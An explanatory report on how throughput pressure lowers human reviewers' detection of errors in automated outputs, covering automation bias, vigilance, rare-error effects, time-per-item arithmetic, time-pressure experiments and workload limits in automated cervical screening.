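# How throughput pressure causes errors by human reviewers of automated outputs

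## What reviewers of automated outputs do and how throughput pressure reaches them

Many organisations have a person review what an automated system produces. The reviewer must either approve, correct or reject each output before it takes effect, or watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Throughput pressure is pressure to handle more items per person per hour. It may come from the volume of work, speed targets, pay or too few staff, and it leaves reviewers less time to notice mistakes. Anyone who sets up a review stage, or has to judge one after an error, must work out how much speed affects the number of missed errors, how to detect this effect in a working department, and who should be held responsible for what a hurried reviewer missed.

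### Three reviewers

In a laboratory that screens for cervical cancer, an imaging machine scans each slide and selects the small areas, called fields, most likely to contain abnormal cells. A laboratory worker examines those fields through a microscope. If they all look normal, the worker can report the slide as normal without examining the rest, so an abnormal cell outside those fields may never be seen by a person.

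When software compares a claim with a health insurer's criteria and marks it for denial, a doctor employed by the insurer must sign the denial. The doctor can read the patient's records first, but doing so adds minutes to a task that otherwise takes a moment.

The third reviewer is a developer working with a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software largely by itself. The agent stops to ask permission before it runs certain commands, such as those that delete files. Nearly all the requests are harmless, and the developer wants to get on with the job.

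All three are what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "in the loop", meaning that they approve each decision. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions, as the developer would by letting the agent run and watching its log. People "over the loop" set objectives and look at aggregate performance, so they have no stream of items to hurry through. Reviewers also differ in expertise, though this does not determine how many items they are given. The laboratory worker and the doctor are experts in the subject matter, while some organisations instead use specialists trained to detect AI failures. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes this division and says that the work design of oversight is overlooked.

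### Counting errors on 1,000 outputs

Suppose a system marks each of 1,000 items "problem" or "clear" and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer then goes through all 1,000 outputs. The numbers are invented.

| What the system marked | Outputs | Reviewer approved | Reviewer changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Problem", rightly | 180 | 175 | 5 |
| "Problem", wrongly | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| "Clear", rightly | 770 | 765 | 5 |
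| "Clear", wrongly | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 | 40 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong before review, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, here 30 (12 plus 18) of 50, or 60%. The override rate is the share of all outputs the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly. It is 4% here, and 10 of the 40 overrides spoiled an output that had been right.

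Of the twenty wrong outputs that got through, twelve were omission errors, in which the reviewer missed a problem because the system had not flagged it. The other eight were commission errors, in which the reviewer accepted a false problem as real and acted on it. The laboratory worker mainly risks omission errors, while the doctor and the developer risk commission errors because they can approve a wrong proposal.

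Managers can get the override rate from their records, but it is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Another reviewer could have changed 40 right outputs and no wrong ones, with the same 4% override rate and a detection rate of zero. Someone who approved everything unread would have been right 950 times in 1,000. That is nominal review, in which approval is recorded without any real examination of the item, and it can look respectable when judged by the accuracy of the finished work. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way is to use seeded errors, known mistakes placed among real items to measure whether reviewers catch them.

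### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking other evidence, even when that evidence is on the same screen. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the aid could err and that their other instruments could not. The aid failed to announce six events, and they missed an average of 2.44 of them. Students without the aid, who therefore watched the instruments, missed an average of 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions for six other events, and the students using it followed an average of 3.92 of those instructions.

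The aided students nevertheless did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100, against 84 for the unaided students. An aid can improve overall performance even when the person using it is poor at catching its mistakes. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it gave proper notice of events about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

Professionals also follow wrong suggestions from automated systems. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. These figures do not carry over directly to a clinic, because the experimenters first built trust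 with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower measure with 28 pathology experts. It counted only cases in which a wrong AI estimate overturned a judgement that the expert had earlier got right alone. It reports a rate of about 7% and cites rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields.

Effort also affects automation bias, which makes the bias relevant to the question of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they held more favourable views of AI.

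A more accurate system may not solve the problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that highly accurate automation increases the bias, leaving clinicians less able to catch the failures that remain. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports, from research on diagnostic aids, that people rely more on better automation but still less than its reliability warrants. These findings are compatible because a reviewer can trust a system too little across a thousand items, wasting time on sound outputs, and still follow it on the few occasions when it is wrong.

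The EU's AI Act covers automation bias in its article on human oversight. Overseers are to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a high-risk system's output, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). On present evidence, awareness is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists training about the bias, exposure to automation failures and prompts to verify among the measures that have had little success.

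### Long watches and rare errors

Attention also declines with time on the task. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of people watching for brief, occasional signals, and found that they detected fewer as the watch went on. In *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research since then, Klein and Feltmate recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate Mackworth's decline, but urging people to pay attention did not. The decline typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

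Researchers still dispute the cause. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe rival accounts in which people run short of mental resources, lose motivation or let their minds wander. They expect that several of these work together. Researchers also dispute what exactly gets worse. Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. A tired inspector might see defects less clearly, or might see them as well as before but become more reluctant to report them.

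A 1995 meta-analysis by J. E. See and colleagues, summarised by Klein and Feltmate, covered four kinds of task. As the number of events per minute rose, the loss of sensitivity over a watch grew steeply in two of them and shrank modestly in the other two. Later critics argued that part of the measured loss is an artefact, because when people already raise almost no false alarms, a change in their criterion for reporting a signal can look like a loss of sensitivity. A faster stream of items may well make attention fade sooner in some jobs, but may not in others.

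The rarity of errors also makes review harder. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same weakness, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn. In 1,000 items, Wolfe's rates would mean 35 misses among 500 targets and 3 among 10. So when a system makes fewer errors, fewer get past the reviewer, but the reviewer catches a smaller share of them and the organisation gets less for the reviewer's wages.

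Caruso, Fox and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before answering "present", a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The shift was also larger when experimenters told participants after every picture whether they had been right. Most reviewers at work get no such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the shift for them.

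The same analysis found no significant difference in the effect of rarity between tasks with short time limits and tasks with none. This doesn't show that hurrying people is safe, because Caruso and colleagues did not test whether time limits cause misses on their own. They also note that tasks with strict deadlines often use simpler displays.

A newer explanation is that people miss rare targets because their attention fades. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare, though they conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect.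 The evidence rests on self-reports and a very simple search. All this research also concerns finding things in pictures, so it fits the cervical slide well but is only an analogy for the doctor's denials and the developer's commands. The analogy is plausible because those reviewers also say yes hundreds of times for each occasion to say no.

### Time per item

Time per item is the working time a reviewer has for examining one output, after subtracting handling, data entry and breaks:

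**time per item = (usable seconds in the shift ÷ number of items) − handling time**

A reviewer who works an eight-hour shift with one hour for breaks and meetings has seven hours, or 25,200 seconds, for reviewing. With 300 items to review, that allows 84 seconds per item. If opening the file, entering the result and closing it take 24 seconds, the reviewer has 60 seconds to examine the item.

An organisation can shorten those 60 seconds by sending more items to the same reviewers or by setting a faster target, which fixes the pace whether or not there is a queue. It can also leave posts empty, so that three reviewers share the 1,200 items that four used to handle.

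| Change | Items per reviewer | Seconds per item, with handling | Time per item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 300 | 84 | 60 |
| A third more items | 400 | 63 | 39 |
| Target of 60 items an hour | 420 | 60 | 36 |
| Three reviewers in place of four | 400 | 63 | 39 |

Handling time per item stays the same as the number of items rises, so the reduction in time per item comes entirely from examination. In the original example, a third more items cuts examination time per item by 35%. If handling took 44 seconds, the same increase would cut examination time from 40 seconds to 19. At 1,050 items in the original example, handling takes all the available time, so any item the reviewer approves has gone unexamined, whatever the reviewer's intentions. A workload cap, which limits how many items one reviewer may handle in a given time, keeps a minimum average time available for examining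 each item, as long as handling time per item does not grow.

The result is an average, so hard cases leave less time for the other items. If ten of the 300 items need five minutes each, the other 290 get about 52 seconds each. With 400 items and the same ten hard cases, the other 390 get about 32 seconds each. The formula also gives only the time available, and a reviewer may use less of it out of habit or boredom, or because pay depends on speed.

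### Fatigue, training and the interface

Throughput pressure is the number of items to review relative to the hours and people available. Departments under this pressure often also have tired reviewers, poor training and poor equipment, so not every error they make is due to speed. Reviewer fatigue can lower the detection rate late in a shift even when time per item has not changed since morning, and a poorly trained reviewer can miss an error even with ample time. The cause can be identified by asking whether more time, rest, training or a better screen would have helped.

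The causes also affect one another. An understaffed team may work both longer and faster. Giving the reviewer with 300 items another half-hour break would cut the time per item from 60 seconds to 54, but Mackworth's results suggest that the break could be worthwhile.

A bad interface does harm partly because every extra click adds to the handling time in the formula, and partly because it makes disagreeing with an output slower than approving it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second, but small decisions about forms involve both. If rejecting an item requires a written reason that takes 40 seconds and approving it takes one click, each rejection uses two-thirds of the time meant for another item.

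## Estimating the cost of speed from controlled experiments

In an experiment, the researcher controls the time per item and knows which outputs are wrong, so they can measure how having less time affects reviewers' accuracy. Most of these experiments last an hour or less, and most use volunteers with no training in the job, so their figures are poor forecasts for any particular department. The experiments are more useful for explaining how hurried people make mistakes and why hurry sometimes appears to do no harm.

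### What a hurried reviewer drops

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for a gun or a knife in 240 X-ray images of luggage. One group had 10 seconds per image and the other had 5. Everyone saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second. The image then went grey, and they had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they looked at before answering.

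When a bag held no weapon, the hurried group stopped searching sooner and uncovered less of the image before calling the bag clear, even though they moved the mouse faster. When a bag did hold a weapon, they uncovered about as much of the image as the other group, but faster, and passed over the weapon more often. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. Most of the loss was in missed weapons, which rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4.0.

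Sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, and the criterion became stricter, so hurried people wanted more evidence before calling something a threat. A stricter criterion is a problem for reviewers of automated outputs, because their job is to flag errors. The experiment may have exaggerated this shift by counting a timeout as an answer of "no threat". But many review queues work the same way, letting an output take effect unless somebody objects.

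Hurried people also relied more on their expectations. Rieger and colleagues put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was outside that quarter, but with 10 seconds they were equally accurate wherever it was. A rushed reviewer who knows where a system usually goes wrong will probably check there first and miss its unusual mistakes.

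A hurried person may also put more weight on the machine's answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) explains this through anchoring. People start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, which takes effort, and when time is short they stop adjusting too soon. Unlike the other changes, this one does not always appear. In the luggage experiment, half the images came with advice from an automated aid, and the group with 5 seconds relied on it no more than the group with 10.

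### Weight of advice

Researchers who want to know how far a person moved towards a machine's answer often use a measure called weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)**

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The software's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative value means they moved away from it. If the advice equals the initial estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the measure leaves out these cases, including those in which both estimates were wrong.

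Whether a high weight on advice helps depends on whether the advice is right. If the true share of tumour cells in the example is 38%, the pathologist should have moved further, but if it is 15%, the software made the estimate worse. One common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so in the second case, moving from 20% to 30% would send an unsuitable sample for testing and could produce a false negative.

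This was the task that Rosbach and colleagues set their 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images alone, and did so again at least two weeks later with software. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. To keep every result between 0 and 1, the researchers used a variant of the formula:

**reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)**

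Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The variant also counts a move away from the advice as reliance, so the figure could rise if hurried estimates simply vary more. But Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that accounts for direction, and it too showed more reliance under the countdown. The weight on the software's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

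The countdown's effect on the number of errors is less clear. The 7% rate of automation bias given earlier was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 aided estimates each. The errors in those cases seemed to be worse with the countdown, missing the true figure by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. But with only 19 cases in each group, and errors within each group varying by nearly 20 points, the difference in severity could be chance. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate rise in frequency.

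Across all the images, the software reduced the effect of time pressure. When experts worked alone, their average error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. When they used the software, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts with more years in the field relied on the software less.

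### When hurry seems to help

Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that time pressure could improve results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises their experiment, in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and they equalled or beat the aid.

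In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task, with aids of differing reliability. Time pressure made them depend more on the aid, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Tunstall and Rice later varied the difficulty of the search and found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to spot, presumably because people need little help finding them.

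A simple model accounts for the pattern. Suppose a person adopts the aid's answer unexamined on a share *w* of items and uses their own judgement on the rest. If the aid is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, then:

**accuracy = w × a + (1 − w) × h**

Hurry lowers the reviewer's own accuracy, *h*, and raises *w*, the share of the aid's answers that the reviewer accepts unexamined. Suppose *h* falls from 80% to 70% and *w* rises from 30% to 70%. Overall accuracy then rises from 84.5% to 87.5% if the aid is right 95% of the time, but falls from 74% to 63% if the aid is right 60% of the time.

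In this model, a person catches a wrong output only by using their own judgement and being right, so the detection rate is (1 − w) × h. Hurrying lowers that rate from 56% to 21%, whichever aid the person has. With the good aid, a hurried person produces better work overall than an unhurried one but catches fewer than half as many of the aid's mistakes. The numbers are invented, and the model optimistically assumes that people judge the items the machine gets wrong as accurately as they judge the others.

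Later experiments have mostly not shown the improvement. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure reduced people's sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image when they were under time pressure and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. Even so, people with the aid never did as well as the aid alone.

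The same researchers also gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray, with a highly reliable aid, a poor one or none. When the advice came before the person's own inspection, time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, it harmed only the people working without one. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either case, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

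### Seeing the advice before or after judging

Swaroop and colleagues also varied the order. They had 316 people spend 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens, using a different set of rules for each alien. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a clock that allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time was up, but there was no penalty for overrunning.

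| | Seconds per alien, no clock → clock | Score, no clock → clock | Followed wrong or second-best advice, no clock → clock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | n/a |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure barely changed the scores of people who received AI advice, but it made those who saw the advice first much more likely to follow it when it was poor. It had a smaller effect on people who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The increase did not appear in a fourth group, which got a random mix of the three arrangements and followed poor advice 50% of the time without time pressure and 44% of the time with it.

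Asking for the reviewer's own answer first takes longer. Under time pressure, participants took 55 seconds per alien, compared with 41 when the advice came first. A department that made this change without lowering its hourly target would be asking for a third more work in the same time. Answering first may also lead people to reject good advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested several ways of delaying or withholding advice, without time pressure, using an AI that was right in 92.5% of cases. None significantly changed overall performance. When people saw the AI's answer only after giving a different one, they followed it less often, even when it was correct.

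Making a judgment before seeing the system's answer does not fully protect a hurried person either. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both were of the same person. Participants answered after the photographs disappeared, then saw the decision of a facial recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after a 10-second look. Some of the extra changes were sensible, because quick first answers were more often wrong and so disagreed with the system more often.

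The final answers were almost as accurate after 2 seconds (77.6%) as after 10 (79.8%). On the pairs that the system got wrong, the system's answer reduced people's accuracy by about 44% of its starting level in the 2-second condition and by 31% in the 10-second condition. This difference is consistent with hurry making people accept more errors, but it was not statistically significant. Each condition included only two system errors, so the experiment was unlikely to show whether hurry has this effect.

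People were also more likely to switch to the system's wrong answer when they were less confident in their first answer. Those who had described it as a guess switched 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had said "definitely".

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how accurate the aid was compared with the person. Hua and colleagues' participants were right about 65% of the time alone and their system was right 92% of the time, so they had good reason to rely on it. In the 5- and 10-second luggage experiment, the aid was right 85% of the time and people working without it were right 88% of the time, so participants had little reason to depend on it when hurried, and they did not. Rieger and colleagues add that the earlier experiments in which hurry increased compliance used much stricter time limits, which may have left people with no alternative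 to following the aid.

Most of these experiments involve finding something in a picture or comparing two pictures, and a search that runs out of time still yields some evidence. A reviewer who must accept or reject a finished proposal reads the proposal first, and may run out of time before checking any evidence. Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* comes closest to this kind of work. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the recommendations less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Making the automation more transparent improved decisions but did not offset the harm done by the shorter time. This suggests that displaying the reasons for a denial may not be enough to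 protect a hurried doctor from error, since the doctor needs time to read them.

The studies also measure different things. Some report the combined accuracy of person and machine, some report how often people followed the machine, and only a few report how often they followed it when it was wrong. There is good evidence that hurry increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance, describes an experiment that gave programmers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, and it assumes that a valid measure must give the one-hour group higher scores. There is less evidence that hurried people accept more *wrong* outputs. Swaroop and colleagues found a clear increase when advice came first, Hua and colleagues had inconclusive results, and Rosbach and colleagues found no change in how often it happened.

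There is much stronger evidence that wrong advice does harm, whether or not people are hurried. In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), people watching for conflicts between aircraft made more errors when the aid gave wrong advice than when they had no aid.

### What happens to 1,000 outputs

A department can therefore speed up review and see its accuracy improve while losing most of its protection against wrong outputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The unhurried reviewer catches 35 of the 50 but also overrides 40 correct outputs. The hurried reviewer catches only 10 and wrongly overrides 5.

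| | No review | Unhurried review | Hurried review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs caught | 0 | 35 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 50 | 15 | 40 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Errors in the finished work | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 70% | 20% |
| Override rate | 0% | 7.5% | 1.5% |

Organisations usually add a reviewer because some of the system's errors are much worse than an unnecessary correction. Missing a cancer, for example, is worse than sending a healthy slide for a second look. A manager who looked only at accuracy would treat these errors as equally harmful and conclude that speeding up had improved the work and that careful review was worse than none.

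If a missed wrong output does *k* times as much harm as a spoiled right one, the unhurried reviewer leaves 15*k* + 40 units of harm and the hurried one leaves 40*k* + 5. The totals are equal when *k* is 1.4. Above that, the unhurried reviewer leaves less harm, and the gap grows with *k*. When *k* is 10, the totals are 190 for unhurried review, 405 for hurried review and 500 for no review.

Speed may not even save money if the organisation wants errors caught. In the earlier example of a reviewer's day, an item took 84 seconds including handling, or 63 seconds when the reviewer had a third more items. At 84 seconds each, 1,000 outputs take about 23 hours 20 minutes to review, and if the reviewer catches 35 errors, each catch takes 40 minutes of work. At 63 seconds, the outputs take 17 hours 30 minutes, and if the reviewer catches 10 errors, each catch takes 105 minutes. The cost per item falls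 by a quarter while the cost per caught error more than doubles, although no experiment shows that a third more items would have so large an effect on the number of errors caught.

Hurry does not always reduce wrong overrides, either. In the 5- and 10-second luggage experiment, false alarms rose along with misses. The pattern in the table requires hurried reviewers to defer to a fairly accurate system, which is most likely when the system is good and agreeing with it is quick. In the annotation experiment, people corrected less when a correction took extra work, which suggests that it is easy to make agreeing the quicker option by accident.

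To use the calculation, an organisation needs its own detection rate and count of wrong overrides at two or more speeds. Using percentages from experiments on luggage X-rays or imaginary aliens would give a precise answer with little evidence to support it.

### What a countdown cannot show about months of work

Time limits in experiments usually apply to one item at a time. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, time pressure in real pathology comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist can spend ten seconds on an easy sample and two minutes on a hard one, which a fixed countdown does not allow. Experiments may therefore exaggerate the harm. They may also understate it, because the countdown ends with the session, while a pathologist has more cases waiting the next morning.

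Habits formed under time pressure may last. Before their main experiment, Swaroop and colleagues ran another in which 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without time pressure. Once people had worked under pressure, they kept working in much the same way after it was removed, including answering faster. If this also happens at work, a department that relaxes its target after a busy month may not regain its old detection rate. But these people were hurried for only five minutes at a time, and the experiment doesn't show how long such a habit lasts, or whether months of practice would instead make reviewers quick and accurate.

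Automated outputs are also wrong far more often in the laboratory than in most workplaces. The AI in the alien experiment gave wrong or second-best advice 40% of the time, and even the accurate facial recognition system was wrong on one pair in thirteen. When only one output in 500 is wrong, reviewers also face the difficulty, described earlier, of spotting rare errors, and these experiments provide little evidence of how that difficulty combines with time pressure.

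Participants in an experiment also face no consequences for their mistakes. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming in a face matching task* suggests that they may agree with an AI more readily for that reason. A doctor who could be sued might check more carefully. But an employee whose manager sees every missed target and hardly any missed errors has a reason to check less carefully, and volunteers in an experiment don't face that pressure for long.

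Experiments that last only a few minutes can underestimate how many errors speed causes, because the effect can grow within a single shift. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed 41 professional screeners at an international airport for four months and measured how many planted images of threats they caught. Twenty-two of the screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while the rest kept to the usual 20 minutes. In the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when the flow of bags was low or average. When the flow was high, screeners examined bags faster and caught fewer threats as the session went on. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

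Even a four-month field study is only partial evidence of how people perform under a throughput target. The flow of bags depended on passenger traffic, so busy sessions may have differed from quiet ones in ways other than pace. The screeners with longer sessions could also stop whenever they felt tired, which someone with 400 items to clear by the end of the day usually cannot do.

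## Measured effects of faster targets in automated cervical screening

Cervical screening is one of the few jobs in which researchers have pushed working professionals to go faster for weeks while colleagues rechecked every item. US regulators also set a legal limit on screeners' workload, with little evidence about accuracy. The studies are small, and the best known of them contains arithmetic errors that weaken its main result. They still resemble hurried review at work more closely than timed laboratory tasks do.

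### What the machine and the technologist each do

The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2003, is one of the machines that select fields on cervical slides. It picks 22 fields per slide by features such as the darkness of the cell nuclei. If any of them looks abnormal, the laboratory worker, called a technologist, must read the whole slide. A whole slide has about 120 fields, according to *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*, a description of the machine and its approval trial by the manufacturer, Hologic.

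The technologist reads the full slide only after noticing something in the 22 fields, so hurrying through them weakens both checks. Elsheikh, a pathologist who chaired a professional task force on screening workloads, notes in a presentation of its work that most missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the selected fields. The machine seems to select fields well. Hologic tested it on 33 slides from patients with known or suspected cancers, and in every case the 22 fields included cells that a technologist classed as abnormal. However, that technologist was looking for abnormal cells to count, not screening an ordinary day's slides.

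### How the limit went from 100 slides to 200

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on several women harmed by missed abnormalities. *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) recounts that technologists at some of the laboratories involved were reading about 200 slides a day or more, all by eye. California already had a limit of 75 slides a day, but it applied only to the number a laboratory could ask a technologist to read. According to *Pap Smears* (Los Angeles Times, May 1988), many laboratories got around the limit by paying technologists per slide, so that they volunteered to read more. The head of the state's technologists' association estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area held two such jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day.

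Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Its regulations allow a technologist to read at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least an eight-hour day. Birdsong told a federal advisory committee that a limit was clearly necessary but that no robust data supported this one. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) quotes another pathologist, Ann Moriarty, making the same complaint.

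When the FDA approved the ThinPrep machine, it accepted a limit of 200 slides a day, because technologists can review more slides when they need to check only the fields the machine presents on most of them. In 2008 it accepted a limit of 170 for a rival machine, FocalPoint, which presents 10 fields per slide. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) explains the FDA's method. The agency started with each technologist's recorded slides and hours from the approval trial. It excluded days of less than four hours and the data of any technologist whose accuracy had fallen. It then took hourly rates near the top of the remaining range and multiplied them by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

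Most of the technologists in the ThinPrep trial worked with the machine for much less than eight hours a day. Hologic reports their average hours and their rates scaled up to eight hours, which together give a rough estimate of how many slides they actually read.

| Laboratory in the trial | Hours screened per day | Slides per day, scaled to 8 hours | Slides per day, approximate actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
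| 1 | 6.0 | 153 | 115 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 109 | 106 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 204 | 115 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 138 | 88 |

The fastest technologist averaged 230 slides a day when scaled to eight hours, but worked an average of 4.2 hours, which comes to about 121 slides. The highest figure in the trial, 320, came from scaling up the same technologist's best hourly rate. At the one laboratory where people screened for nearly a full day, the average was 109.

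Working fast for half a day did no apparent harm in the trial. At laboratory 3, the fastest, technologists caught 94.2% of abnormal slides with the machine and 80.6% without it, although the laboratory had only 103 abnormal slides. But the trial could not show whether anyone can sustain 25 slides an hour for eight hours, as a daily limit of 200 slides permits. Faison defended scaling the trial's rates to a full day as suitable for setting an upper limit, but not for setting everyday productivity.

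### Why a fields-only slide counts as half

The original labelling was unclear about how to count a slide that a technologist had first checked by its fields and then read in full. Many laboratories counted it once. A technologist could therefore check the fields of 200 slides, read 100 of them in full, which was the whole legal allowance for full readings, and still appear to be within the limit. According to Paxton, inspectors from different bodies also counted differently.

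In July 2010 the FDA published a single rule for counting slides toward a reviewer's daily limit. A slide counts as 0.5 if the reviewer checks only the fields the machine selected, 1 if the reviewer reads the whole slide without those fields, and 1.5 if the reviewer does both. The total may not exceed 100 in an eight-hour day.

Faison showed how the weights were derived. At 100 slides in 480 minutes, a full reading takes 4.8 minutes. Technologists in the ThinPrep trial read 22% of slides in full, so a day of 200 slides would include 44 full readings, taking about 211 minutes. The other 269 minutes, spread over 200 slides, leave about 1.35 minutes to check the fields on each, so a fields-only slide should count as 0.28 and a slide with both checks as 1.28. The FDA rounded these up to 0.5 and 1.5 to make the rule simpler and safer.

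If a technologist reads 22% of slides in full, each slide counts as 0.72 of a slide on average, so the technologist reaches the 100-slide limit after about 139 slides. A technologist who reads none in full may still review 200. Allowing more slides to people who read fewer in full is reasonable as a measure of time, but unhelpful if hurried technologists are skipping full readings they ought to do. The original weights also rest on the 100-slide limit, which had no robust data behind it, and on a figure of 200 that nobody in the trial reached over a full day.

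### 2.4 seconds a field

Elsheikh's task force calculated how long a technologist can look at each field at the limit of 200 slides in eight hours, which allows 144 seconds per slide. The task force allowed 48 seconds for handling and aligning the slide and 43 for work on the laboratory's computer, such as checking the patient's history and entering the result. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

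| Slides in 8 hours | Seconds per slide | Seconds left for the fields | Seconds per field |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 144 | 53 | 2.4 |
| 150 | 192 | 101 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 288 | 197 | 9.0 |

Because handling time per slide is fixed, doubling the number of slides cuts the time per field by almost three-quarters. This calculation leaves out breaks and full readings. With one hour of breaks, a technologist reviewing 200 slides would have 35 seconds per slide to view the fields, or 1.6 seconds per field.

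The figure of 91 seconds per slide is an estimate. If clerks did the computer work, technologists would have 96 seconds per slide at the same limit. But computer work is also one reason to distrust the 200-slide limit. According to Elsheikh, the approval trials did not time detailed history checks or entering results, whereas the daily limit in Hologic's labelling covers both.

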